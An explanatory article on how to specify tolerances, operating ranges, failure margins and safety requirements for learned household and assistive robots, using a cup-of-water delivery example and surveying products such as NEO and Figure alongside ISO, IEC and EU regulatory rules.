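# Specifying tolerances and failure margins for learned household and assistive robots

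## Learned robots in homes and care, and the vocabulary of tolerances

A trained neural network controls a learned robot's motions, whereas an older robot follows steps an engineer wrote. Several companies now build learned robots for private homes and for care, to tidy, fold laundry, fetch things and help people who cannot easily do these jobs themselves. In engineering, a *tolerance* is the amount by which a quantity may depart from its nominal value while the result remains acceptable. Engineers write tolerances into the drawing of a part or the program of a factory arm, but they cannot write them into a neural network in the same way. The designer of a learned robot therefore has to state what the robot must achieve and then test whether it does.

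The example task from here on is for a mobile robot arm (an arm on a wheeled base) to pick up a cup of water in the kitchen and bring it to a person sitting in a chair. This is routine for a human helper, but the robot has to carry an open container, move through a room that nobody has arranged for the task, and approach a person.

### The machines on offer in late 2026

The best-known general household robots have a roughly human shape. NEO, from the American company 1X, is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body under a knitted suit. Figure 03, from the Californian company Figure, is about as tall but twice as heavy. Infobae's *La carrera de los robots humanoides se intensifica* (2026) lists its weight as 61 kilograms, its maximum load as 20 kilograms and its top speed as 1.2 metres per second. An assistive arm does a narrower job. It is mounted on a wheelchair, table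 or small wheeled base, and it lifts food to a person's mouth, pulls a sleeve over an elbow, or fetches what the person cannot reach.

Households can order NEO, a robot made by 1X. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced a price of $20,000, or $499 a month under a later subscription, with first deliveries in the United States in 2026 and in other countries from 2027. It said that from the first day the robot would open doors for guests, turn off the lights at night and fetch items. According to OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*, 1X planned to deliver by December and had not specified which functions would work without a person. Figure was building a robot an hour by April 2026, but Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes its latest household software, Helix 2.5, as a research milestone and not a product on sale. Tau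 Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sells cleaning visits instead of robots. People remotely pilot two of its machines to clean a home for $60 a week, or $100 for a single visit.

Household robot companies commonly use remote operators. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* recounts a day The Wall Street Journal spent with NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025. The robot completed no task on its own; a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that in an early press trial, also under human control, NEO took more than a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. 1X openly sells remote control as a feature called Expert Mode. The owner schedules a session and gives a 1X employee access by voice or phone, and the rings at the robot's ears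 change colour while that person is connected. Each session also supplies training data. 1X has blocked all cooking at launch.

How much NEO can do alone is less clear. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that it is limited to tasks of roughly 30 seconds, and that the Chinese maker Unitree also tells its customers to expect remote operation for most tasks. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has promised that NEO will handle most tasks by itself during 2026, though not very well at first. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), Tau cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl says the company's robot can already vacuum and mop without help. These are mostly companies' descriptions of their own products, and a buyer could not work out from them how often a robot would succeed in bringing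 a cup of water.

The pilots make tolerances harder to measure. A chore finished in Expert Mode is evidence about how a person and a robot perform together, but hardly any evidence about the neural network that will control the same arm the next morning. A test record therefore has to show whether a person or the network was in control at each point.

Failures can have more serious consequences in care than in housework, and the research on care robots mostly concerns machines other than household humanoids. Market Business News describes a 2025 review in the journal *Geriatric Nursing* of 41 studies of robots for emotional support, communication, physical help and health management. The reviewers found benefits for depression and quality of life, but also concerns about usability and safety. This research doesn't establish that a humanoid robot built for housework can safely give personal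 care.

### How a learned policy produces a motion

A *learned policy* is a trained neural network that turns camera images and other sensor readings into robot motions. Much of its training usually comes from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task, often with a headset and hand controllers, while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's command at each instant. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, which may number in the billions, until its output for each recorded scene comes close to the recorded command. In its simplest form, training searches for the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible:

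(1/N) Σ L( π_θ(o_i, c_i), a_i )

Here o_i is the i-th of N recorded observations, c_i is the instruction that went with it ("bring the cup"), a_i is the demonstrator's command, π_θ(o_i, c_i) is the network's output, and L measures the gap between output and command. The formula has no term for spilled water. If the demonstrators kept the cup upright, the policy will mostly do the same in scenes that resemble theirs. The formula does not specify how far a scene can differ before the cup tips.

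A policy that also takes instructions in ordinary language is a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes one. Given the instruction "clean the bedroom", the model first produces a short text for the next step, such as "pick up the pillow". It then uses that step and the sensor readings to produce a block of 50 motor commands, enough for one second of movement. It generates the commands by flow matching, a procedure that starts with random numbers and reshapes them into a plausible motion. Two runs from the same starting scene can therefore differ, which is one reason a single good demonstration proves little.

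Figure's Helix system has a similar division. One network interprets the scene and the request, and a faster one turns the result into movement. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the faster network takes input from head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and readings of the body's own position, and it outputs commands for every joint from the legs to the fingers. Unlike the parts that learn from demonstrations, a lower layer was trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 environments at once, with conditions varied at random so that its training would carry over to real robots.

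Physical Intelligence also tested how training data affects a policy's limits. The company compared π0.5 trained on all its data with versions that each lacked one source but were otherwise the same, and had them move objects on instruction. With all the data, the success rate on unfamiliar kinds of object was 94%. It fell to 74% without the images and text from the web, and to 31% without the recordings of stationary robot arms in many other homes.

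On familiar objects, removing the web data made almost no difference (82% against 83%). A team that had tested only with familiar objects would have judged the two versions equally good, though one would have done much worse in a house with unfamiliar objects. The full model scored higher on unfamiliar objects than on familiar ones, so the two tests were evidently not equally hard, and the useful comparison is between versions within one test. Performance also rose steadily with the number of training environments, and at about 100 it came close to that of a model trained in the test environment itself.

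### What the designer sets and what the designer measures

Tolerances are easier to specify for a machined part. A designer who wants a shaft to turn in a bearing writes 20 millimetres on the drawing, with an allowance of perhaps two hundredths of a millimetre either way. The machinist works to that figure, and an inspector measures the shaft and passes or scraps it. A programmed factory arm is nearly as easy to specify. An engineer enters the positions, a fixture holds the workpiece where the program requires it, and a fence keeps people out. A factory can do much of this even with a humanoid robot. Market Business News notes that BMW added barriers and partitions when an earlier Figure model spent ten months at one of its plants, moving more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts. A robot bringing someone a cup of water can't be fenced off from people, because it has to reach the person who wants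 the water.

Household robots do come with traditional tolerances. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists a repeatability of 0.1 millimetres, an accuracy of 1 millimetre and a torque accuracy of 2% for the drives that move the joints. These figures describe how closely the machinery follows a command. If the policy commands the hand to close four centimetres to the left of the cup, accurate drives will put it there and the hand will miss the cup. 1X lists no rate of completed chores alongside these figures, though the designer of a cup-carrying robot needs that rate far more than the repeatability figure.

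A designer can still put ordinary programmed limits around a learned policy, such as a cap on arm speed that the network cannot override. The designer sets that cap and can rely on it much as on a shaft's diameter. But finding a cup or detecting that a person has moved a chair depends on the learned policy, and for those abilities the designer can only state a requirement, supply data and measure the robot's performance.

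### The terms, applied to a cup of water

The figures below are for illustration and describe no actual product.

The *operating range* is the stated set of homes, objects, users, tasks and conditions in which the robot is supposed to work. Engineers also call it the operational design domain. For the cup, it might cover flats on one level with hard floors, rigid cups six to nine centimetres wide, cold water, ordinary room lighting, and an adult who sits upright and can reach out with at least one hand. A paper cup or a person lying in bed would be outside this range.

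Within the range, the designer sets *tolerances*. Suppose the cup should end up on a side table, 30 centimetres from the person's better hand. It can be up to five centimetres off in any direction, since the person can still reach it easily and it still stands clear of the table's edge. The cup should stay upright on the way, but it can tilt by up to 15 degrees.

The *failure margin* is the distance between the robot's permitted operating limit and the point at which it fails or does harm. Suppose a robot carries a straight-sided cup eight centimetres wide, with the water two centimetres below the rim. The water reaches the rim when the tangent of the tilt angle equals 2/4, or at about 27 degrees, so a limit of 15 degrees leaves a margin of about 12 degrees when the cup is at rest or in steady motion. If the robot accelerates at two metres per second squared, the water's surface leans by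 about another 11.5 degrees, which removes almost all of the margin in the worst direction. A margin is therefore incomplete unless the designer also states the conditions under which it holds.

A *success criterion* is the written, measurable rule that decides whether a trial counts as a success. "Brings the water" is too vague, because two observers will disagree about a half-full cup at the far end of the table. A usable version might require that, within three minutes of the request, the cup stands within five centimetres of the specified spot, holds at least 90% of its water, and is no longer in the gripper. Figure wrote such rules for its trial of Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), a folded towel passed if its four corners met to within an inch and the robot took no more than three minutes.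 Figure fixed the rules before the trials began, which kept anyone from relaxing them after watching a near miss.

A *safety requirement* must hold whether or not the task succeeds. For example, the arm must not press on a person with more than a set force, and the robot must not spill a hot drink on anyone or leave a puddle where somebody walks. A higher task success rate does not justify more violations of these conditions.

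*Safe non-completion* means ending a task unfinished in a stable state that harms nobody. For example, if the gripper cannot get a firm hold on a cup, the robot leaves it on the counter, folds its arm and tells the person that it won't be bringing water. Stopping may not be enough, because an arm that halts with a full cup above someone's lap will spill it if nudged.

### Success, harmless failure and harm

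The person scoring a trial has to answer two separate questions, whether the cup arrived as specified and whether anything broke a safety requirement. A failed delivery may be harmless, and a robot can harm someone or something even while delivering the cup perfectly, so harm should not be scored as a severe kind of task failure.

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Cup arrives as specified** | The person drinks | The cup is in place, but the base rolled over the person's foot on the way |
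| **Cup does not arrive** | The robot cannot grip the cup, leaves it on the counter and reports this | The cup slips and breaks, and the person treads on the pieces |

Both entries in the right-hand column count as harm, whether or not the robot delivered the water. Some of this harm is easy to miss. If the robot pushes a walking frame aside to reach the table and then delivers the water without spilling any, the trial fully meets the success criterion even though the person can no longer stand up safely.

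Tau's cleaning visits are real cases, but human pilots were heavily involved, so they are weak evidence about any learned policy. Newsroom America reports that on a reporter's first booking, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote pilot's equipment. The flat stayed dirty and the company waived the charge. From the account, this failure seems to have been harmless. The second visit went better and the robot did clean, but it also knocked things over and left taps dripping. Someone who scored only the cleaning would have missed those problems. NEO's near fall at the dishwasher doesn't fit neatly into any of the three outcomes. It harmed nobody, but the 30-kilogram robot almost fell onto a kitchen floor, and a careful test team would log it as a near miss.

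A single success rate hides these differences. Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its trials, and Figure counted any run in which a person stepped in for safety as a failure. That rule is a strict and sensible way to count successes, but the remaining 44% combines runs in which the robot left a task with a towel unfinished and runs in which someone had to step in for safety. A family deciding whether to let the robot near a grandparent would want separate figures for the two.

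### The order of work

The designer starts with what standards and the law require the maker to state, then writes down the operating range and the events that must never happen in it. The designer then sets task tolerances, with a share of the permitted error for each part of the robot; limits on force, speed and stopping near the person; and an acceptable rate for each kind of failure, with enough trials to support it. Testing concentrates on the edges of the operating range, such as the widest cup, the dimmest room and the lowest chair, because a policy that works well in the middle may fail abruptly there. The trials have to cover many homes and users, since a hundred deliveries to one person in one flat are weak evidence of how the robot will perform in another. The maker has to keep checking the margin after delivery, because grippers wear, people rearrange their furniture and the maker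 updates the software. The designer usually has to repeat some of these steps. When the robot misses a requirement, the designer can gather more training data, change the hardware or narrow the operating range, and then has to test again.

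## What standards and law require the maker to state

A technical standard is a voluntary agreement among manufacturers, test houses, researchers and public bodies on how to build or test a product. In the European Union it can also have legal weight. EU product law sets general safety aims, and a product that follows a *harmonised standard*, one the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the aims that standard covers. Elsewhere the pressure to comply is mostly commercial. Carole Franklin of the American trade group A3, quoted in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*, says that standards are not law but that companies have to comply once customers or regulators ask for a certificate. The maker of a cup-carrying robot has to write a great deal about the robot's purpose and hazards, but these documents set few numerical targets for the robot to meet.

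### ISO 13482 and its revision

The central standard for robots that share space with people outside factories is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization. The current edition (ISO, 2014) covers personal care robots, including ones that touch people, but excludes toys, industrial robots, medical devices and anything that travels faster than 20 kilometres an hour. The second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft in the approval phase in June 2026. It will cover "service robots" in private and professional use, and it drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity and riding in lifts. The 2014 edition stays current until ISO publishes the new one.

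*Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the draft ISO put to a vote in 2024, addresses hazards one at a time. For most of them, the maker first removes the hazard by design, then adds protective measures against what remains, warns the user about the rest, and verifies the result. One clause covers instability while carrying loads. For the cup robot, the maker might first make the base wide and heavy enough that the outstretched arm cannot tip it, then add a control function that slows the base when the arm is extended, print the maximum load in the manual, and test whether the robot stays upright. Other clauses cover collisions, physical contact, mental stress, navigation and "autonomous decisions and actions".

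Much of this depends on a risk assessment, in which the maker lists the ways the robot could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and decides what to do about it. The draft defines "allowed contact" as any contact with the robot that the manufacturer permits. The maker therefore decides whether the gripper may brush the hand reaching for the cup, or the arm may touch a shoulder, and has to justify the decision.

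The draft also draws on older machinery standards, including one that calculates how far a safeguard must be from a machine based on how fast people approach the machine. A footnote requires anyone using those figures, including the maker of a care robot, to consider whether they suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

A maker that follows the draft states the robot's intended use, its permitted contacts, the space it works in, its safety functions and the warnings its users need. But the draft mainly covers human safety, so a robot that fails to bring water nine times in ten could conform if those failures harm no one.

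### Should the standard set limits?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, thinks the revision leaves too much open. Lee argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that safety in a home depends on the robot and the person together, because each changes what the other does next. Suppose the person leans forward to take the cup, the robot moves the cup to avoid the approaching hand, and the person overreaches and slides off the chair. This could happen without the arm ever exceeding a speed or force limit.

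According to Lee, the standard acknowledges such hazards, including unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but contains no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for them. Lee rejects narrowing the operating range as a solution, since a robot that is safe only with healthy adults in standardised rooms is hardly a domestic robot. Someone must also decide whose gait and whose idea of acceptable risk should set the baseline, yet the working groups do not systematically include older adults, who are often the main intended users of care robots.

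Part of this criticism is too broad. The 2024 draft has a verification subclause for most hazards, including autonomous decisions, and a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform. A companion ISO document, *Application of ISO 13482*, describes safety tests. ISO standards have no means of enforcement, so that falls to the law.

The narrower complaint is better supported. Under the companion document, the manufacturer chooses the tests and their parameters based on its own risk assessment, and may decide that entirely different tests are acceptable. One maker could test the handover of a cup with a motionless dummy and another with volunteers whose hands shake, and a buyer would have trouble comparing the results. Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) raised similar complaints in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, which identified gaps in the 2014 edition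 and called for a new standard for robots in public places.

There is still a decent case for leaving limits to risk assessment. The introduction to the 2024 draft notes that the same hazardous situation can carry a different level of risk from one robot to the next. An arm speed that suits a 60-kilogram humanoid might be needlessly slow for a feeding arm of a few kilograms, and too fast for either robot when it is holding a cup of hot tea. The abstract of the current edition, from ISO (2014), also warned that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts existed at the time. Any limit the committee set would therefore have been a guess, and makers would have designed to it. With twelve years or more between editions, it would also have been hard to correct.

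Standards committees can write limits when they have the data. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) describes how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, incorporated an earlier specification containing force limits for different regions of the body. Force is easy to define and measure, but there is no agreed unit for tempting a person to lean too far. A numerical limit on that kind of interaction would be premature. However, a committee could specify a handover test and the range of people who take part, and require makers to publish the result, without choosing a pass mark.

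### Test methods without pass marks

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 62849 comes close to this for driving around a house. It gives methods for measuring the performance of household robots, and its European edition came out in January 2026. iTeh Standards' *January 2026* (2026) gives the scope as indoor robots on wheels or tracks, up to 1.75 metres tall and 70 centimetres wide, with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, excluding floor cleaners. The cup robot's wheeled base could qualify, but a walking humanoid would not.

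The tests measure how a robot handles thresholds, ramps, cables and obstacles, how accurately it reaches a position, how lighting affects it and how much energy it uses. The tester needs at least three units of each model and a room at 23 ± 5 °C with lighting of about 200 lux. Instruments must track the robot's position to within a centimetre. The tester must also record the software version, which is important for a learned robot because an update can change its behaviour without changing its hardware.

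IEC 62849 sets no minimum performance and does not directly address safety, so a maker can follow it and still report that its robot fails to cross a two-centimetre threshold. Testing three units in a laboratory provides evidence about differences between machines but very little about differences between homes. The main tests cover travel, not handling, so a robot that drops every cup it picks up could still do well on all of them.

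The IEC is preparing a separate standard on the safety of household robots. BSI, the British standards body, released the draft for comment in January 2026 as *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026), subtitled "Safety – Particular requirements". In the IEC's series on household appliances, "particular requirements" are rules for one kind of product that add to the general rules on matters such as electric shock and fire. A maker can prepare for IEC 63682 now, but it cannot obtain a certificate of conformity until the text is final, and the requirements may change before then.

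Walking robots that balance actively may fall on someone if their power fails, unlike robots on a broad wheeled base, which stay up. ISO is writing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, which Franklin expects around May 2028. But ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. In ZDNet Korea's *애질리티로보틱스 "휴머노이드, 집보다 공장이 먼저"*, the project's leader, a safety engineer at the robot maker Agility Robotics, explains that factories come first because they can control who enters and train their workers, while a home may have a baby or a pet in it. That order is sensible engineering, but companies are already selling humanoids to households and won't have this standard to work from.

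### Performance levels, and why a learned policy has none

The rules for *safety functions* do include numbers. A safety function is a part of the control system that protects people, such as an emergency stop or a circuit that cuts power to the drives when the arm moves too fast. Universal Robots explains that ISO 13849-1 rates a safety function's dependability by *performance level*, from a (lowest) to e (highest), based on the risk of a dangerous failure per hour of operation. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone when needed.

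| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to about 330,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

At level d, a dangerous failure is unlikely in any one robot, but it becomes likely across a large fleet. If 10,000 robots each work two hours a day, they run for 7.3 million hours a year. At the weak end of level d, the maker should expect about seven dangerous failures of that function across the fleet each year. These failures don't necessarily injure anyone. If the speed limiter fails while the arm is moving slowly, the failure has no effect unless the arm speeds up before someone finds the fault.

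The maker first works out which level a function needs. The contents list of ISO's draft revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, includes subclauses on judging how severe the harm could be, how probable it is and whether the person could avoid it. An 85-year-old in a deep armchair can't step back from a robot arm as a factory worker can, which raises the required level.

The maker must then show that the design reaches that level. For a speed limiter with two sensors and two processors that can each cut the power, an engineer looks up how long each component lasts on average before it fails dangerously, works out what share of those failures the system would detect by itself, and checks that a single cause, such as a voltage spike, is unlikely to disable both channels. The engineer calculates the failure rate from these figures and the circuit layout. Software has no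 wear rate, so the standard instead governs how it is developed. Engineers write a specification, derive the code from it, review and test each part, and manage every change.

A learned policy fits neither half of this procedure. Most of its dangerous errors come from misinterpreting a scene, and no component breaks when it mistakes a clear plastic cup for empty space. Every robot running the same network may make that mistake in the same kitchen. A second processor running a copy of the network helps if a chip breaks, but both copies will tend to misread the cup. Engineers also can't trace the network's billions of parameters back to a written specification of what a cup or a person is. The failure rate per hour depends on the home too, since a household that owns only clear plastic cups will see the error every day.

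The maker could in principle measure the rate of dangerous failures from use, without examining the network's internals, but for performance level d that would take millions of hours without a dangerous failure, and the result would become less relevant with the next update. The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives guidance on using AI in safety functions, but no procedure for converting a network's test results into a performance level.

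Makers usually avoid this problem by keeping the learned policy out of the safety functions and having a conventional, rated circuit enforce limits such as the cap on arm speed. This works well for hazards that simple sensors can detect, but less well for spills, because a speed limiter cannot detect whether a cup contains cold water or hot tea, or whether somebody's lap is underneath. For such hazards, the maker still depends on the unrated policy and has to either support it with test results or remove the hazard, for instance by excluding hot drinks.

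### The EU Machinery Regulation

EU law also treats machine learning in safety functions as a special case. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), on machinery, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, but IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, lists the official correction.

The maker of a household robot should first check whether the Regulation covers its product. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover. A robot vacuum cleaner fits that description. It is less clear whether a mobile arm that carries drinks to people does, so a careful maker would record its reasoning.

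For machines the Regulation does cover, the essential safety requirements include rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions made by software-based safety systems, and the maker must keep those data for a year so that authorities can check them. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards from changes in behaviour that the maker intends and can foresee when it puts the machine on sale.

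The cup robot's task and movement space might be limited to the ground floor of one flat, arm positions no higher than the seated person's chest, and carrying rigid cups of cold water. The Regulation doesn't prescribe the space's size or level of detail. Movement limits are easier to enforce, since ordinary software can stop the base at a doorway. Task limits are harder to enforce with a vision-language-action model, which will accept "bring me the kettle" as readily as "bring me the cup". The maker needs either a check outside the model to reject the kettle request or evidence that the model reliably refuses it.

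The wording does not make clear whether a network counts as "self-evolving" if its parameters stay fixed after training. A maker could argue that the term covers only robots that keep learning in the home, but it would be taking a legal risk to avoid defining a space that it needs for its own tests anyway.

The Regulation requires an independent body to assess any self-evolving system based on machine learning that performs a safety function. In many other cases, makers can assess their own machines. The requirement gives makers a second reason, besides the missing performance level, to leave safety functions to conventional circuits.

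### The AI Act's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the makers of *high-risk* AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Those duties do not apply yet because an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), rules for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, are now due to apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI that is a safety component of a product under certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, are due to apply from 2 August 2028. Fetching water is not on the list of sensitive uses, but the list could cover a companion robot that infers its owner's emotions.

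Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that lawmakers moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws, so fewer of the Act's duties apply to robots that count as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) instead requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. Orrick gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline.

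In the meantime, makers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists only one of these as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. A maker that starts selling in 2027 will therefore have to base its case on the general machinery requirements and its own evidence.

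The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Orrick explains that AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. On a plain reading, I think the policy that carries the cup probably still counts if the cup can contain hot tea, because a failure could scald someone, even though the policy is there for convenience.

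### When an assistive robot is a medical device

Whether a robot is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, medical purposes include treating or alleviating disease and alleviating or compensating for an injury or disability. The label, instructions and sales material count as evidence of the intended purpose. A robot arm advertised for bringing drinks to the sofa is a household product, but the same arm is probably a medical device if its maker advertises it as a way for people with paralysed hands to drink unaided.

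American federal law applies a similar test, covering products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. The Food and Drug Administration has a category of "daily activity assist devices", which are adapted utensils and aids that help a patient with a specific function such as eating or dressing. A feeding arm sold to patients resembles these more closely than a general housekeeping robot does.

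ISO 13482 does not cover robots with a medical purpose, although the 2024 draft still applies to a robot with several intended uses if one of them falls within its scope. The maker of a medical robot uses medical standards instead, such as IEC 60601-1 on electrical equipment, and in the EU must also produce a clinical evaluation. The AI Act's product rules apply from August 2028 if the device needs assessment by an independent body. Devices in the lowest risk class generally do not need this assessment.

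A medical device already on sale by that date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Legal 500 notes that this is assessed for each type and model. For a learned robot, it is hard to say which software updates count as a significant change, since a new policy can alter how the arm approaches a person's face while the hardware stays the same.

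## Writing down the operating range and what must never happen

Standards and law let makers choose the figures in an operating range, and makers of existing robots mostly provide a list of warnings. PAL Robotics' *TIAGo Pro Safety and regulatory reference*, for a wheeled robot with arms, gives more numbers than most. The company permits floors with up to 5% unevenness and temperatures from 0 to 40 °C, and requires people and pets to stay at least half a metre away while the robot moves. It rules out carpets, complete darkness and loose cables that could catch in the wheels and pull other objects over. Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* covers a mobile arm for researchers that is not certified for use in consumers' homes. Users must keep it three metres from stairs and watch for toppling at thresholds.

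Under rules like these, nobody could use a robot to bring a cup of water. PAL Robotics forbids placing open containers of liquid on its robot, and so does temi's *Safety Warning*, which covers a home robot with a tray. A moving arm also can't stay half a metre from a person while setting down a cup 30 centimetres from their hand. A maker that wants to sell a robot for this task has to replace the prohibition with conditions under which the robot can do it safely.

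Those conditions need numbers, because a ban on "completely dark settings" doesn't specify a light level to test at. The table below gives an operating range for the cup robot, using illustrative figures like those in the earlier example.

| Condition | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Hard and dry, slope of 0–2% | A 2% slope leans the base by about 1 degree, which the arm can correct; a 5% slope leans it by nearly 3 |
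| Thresholds and doorways | Steps of 0–1 cm, openings at least 80 cm wide | A higher step jolts the water and may topple the robot; the base is 50 cm wide |
| Lighting | 100–1,000 lux at the cup | Covers a well-lit evening and a bright day; the training data contain few scenes outside these levels |
| Cup size | 6–9 cm wide, 8–12 cm tall | The gripper opens to 11 cm, which leaves 1 cm on each side of the widest cup |
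| Water | 150–300 ml, at least 2.5 cm below the rim | In the widest cup, the water reaches the rim at 29 degrees; a 15-degree tilt plus the lean from accelerating at 2 m/s² comes to about 26.5 |
| Mass | 0.2–0.7 kg with water | Covers a light plastic cup and a heavy mug |
| Friction | Coefficient of at least 0.4 between finger pad and cup | Two fingers must then press with about 9 newtons each to hold 0.7 kg; the gripper can press with 20 |
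| Water temperature | 5–30 °C | A spill cannot scald anyone |
| People | One seated adult, seat 40–55 cm high; at most two other adults | The robot can track three people at once |
| Children and pets | None in the rooms the robot uses | They move fast and low down, where the arm can hide them from the camera |
| Surroundings | Nothing within 10 cm of the cup, no cable within 30 cm | The fingers need room, and the cup must not drag anything with it |
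| Task | One cup per trip, from counter to side table, up to 15 m | At 0.25 m/s the drive takes one of the three minutes allowed |

Some rows depend on others. The eight-centimetre cup in the earlier example spilled at a tilt of about 27 degrees. In a nine-centimetre cup filled to the same level, the water reaches the rim at 24 degrees, so a robot could stay within its tilt limit and still spill while accelerating. Allowing the wider cup therefore meant lowering the fill level.

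Someone also has to be able to check each condition. An installer can measure the doorways once, and the robot can weigh the cup as it lifts it. But no household knows a cup's coefficient of friction (the sideways pull a grip can resist, divided by the force pressing the surfaces together). The manual has to specify a dry cup free of soap and oil, and the maker has to establish that such cups reach a coefficient of 0.4. Temperature is harder to check, because hot and cold water can look the same to a camera. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot can't reason about hazards its sensors miss, and gives the example of a robot with no sense of smell serving spoiled milk. The cup robot needs a temperature sensor, or the maker has to rely on the household never to fill the cup with hot tea.

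The lighting row is incomplete too, because lux measures the amount of light, not its direction. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of household tests, includes pressing a coffee machine's button under side lighting and brief flashes. Either can change how the button looks while the room stays between 100 and 1,000 lux. A fuller row would also exclude a bare lamp or sunny window directly behind the cup.

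The row on children and pets is stricter than current practice. PAL Robotics and temi allow children under 13 near their robots if an adult supervises, and Amazon's *Safety & Compliance Information for Astro* describes its household robot as unsuitable only around small pets and children under three. Excluding all children and pets rules out many homes, but a maker can relax the row once tests support the change.

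The maker must also list the excluded tasks, which here would include handling hot drinks, handling any object other than a cup, and holding the cup to someone's mouth. For each one, the maker must state how the robot should respond. For example, if someone asks for tea, the robot should decline before it picks anything up.

### Requirements that outlast the task

The safety requirements have to hold even when something outside the written operating range happens, such as a neighbour's cat walking in halfway through a delivery. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, use a standard distinction between *liveness*, "something good eventually happens", and *safety*, "something bad never happens". Delivering the water is a liveness requirement, and not spilling it on anyone is a safety requirement.

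Watanabe and colleagues apply this distinction to learning from demonstrations. In their example, an underwater vehicle has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish without damaging coral. People state the coral rule, and the algorithm infers the task from examples while enforcing that rule throughout learning. In their experiments, the learned task descriptions never included unsafe behaviour. This guarantee covers a compact model of permitted event sequences, not a neural policy. The approach still suits a household robot, because demonstrations can show it how to fetch a cup while the designer writes down what must never happen.

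For the cup robot, the list might start like this:

- The robot does not spill water on a person or an animal.
- It does not let go of the cup until a stable surface supports it.
- It does not roll onto anyone's foot or push away a walking aid.
- It does not leave water or broken crockery on the floor without alerting someone.

Each rule starts and ends independently of the request. The rule about letting go starts when the fingers close on the cup and ends when a surface supports its weight. If the person says "never mind" while the robot is in the hallway, the delivery is over, but the robot still has to put the cup somewhere safe. If the designer had written only "carry the cup carefully to the table", cancelling the task would also have cancelled the requirement to be careful.

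### The argument for open-world safety

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a household robot should keep to its stated safety requirements in situations unlike those its makers used to develop it, even when it can't finish the task. They limit the argument to physical harm and support it with thought experiments and other researchers' results, not experiments of their own.

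Their imaginary robot, Tony, carries a hot drink past a person or a dog and must not spill it on either. Tsai and colleagues group the unfamiliar conditions by source:

- **The home:** a chair moves into the robot's path.
- **The robot's state and history:** a new task arrives while it is still holding the drink.
- **The command:** someone asks it to go unsafely fast.
- **A fault or an attack:** the robot fails to notice a person, or someone alters its plan.
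- **The physics:** the floor is more slippery than expected.

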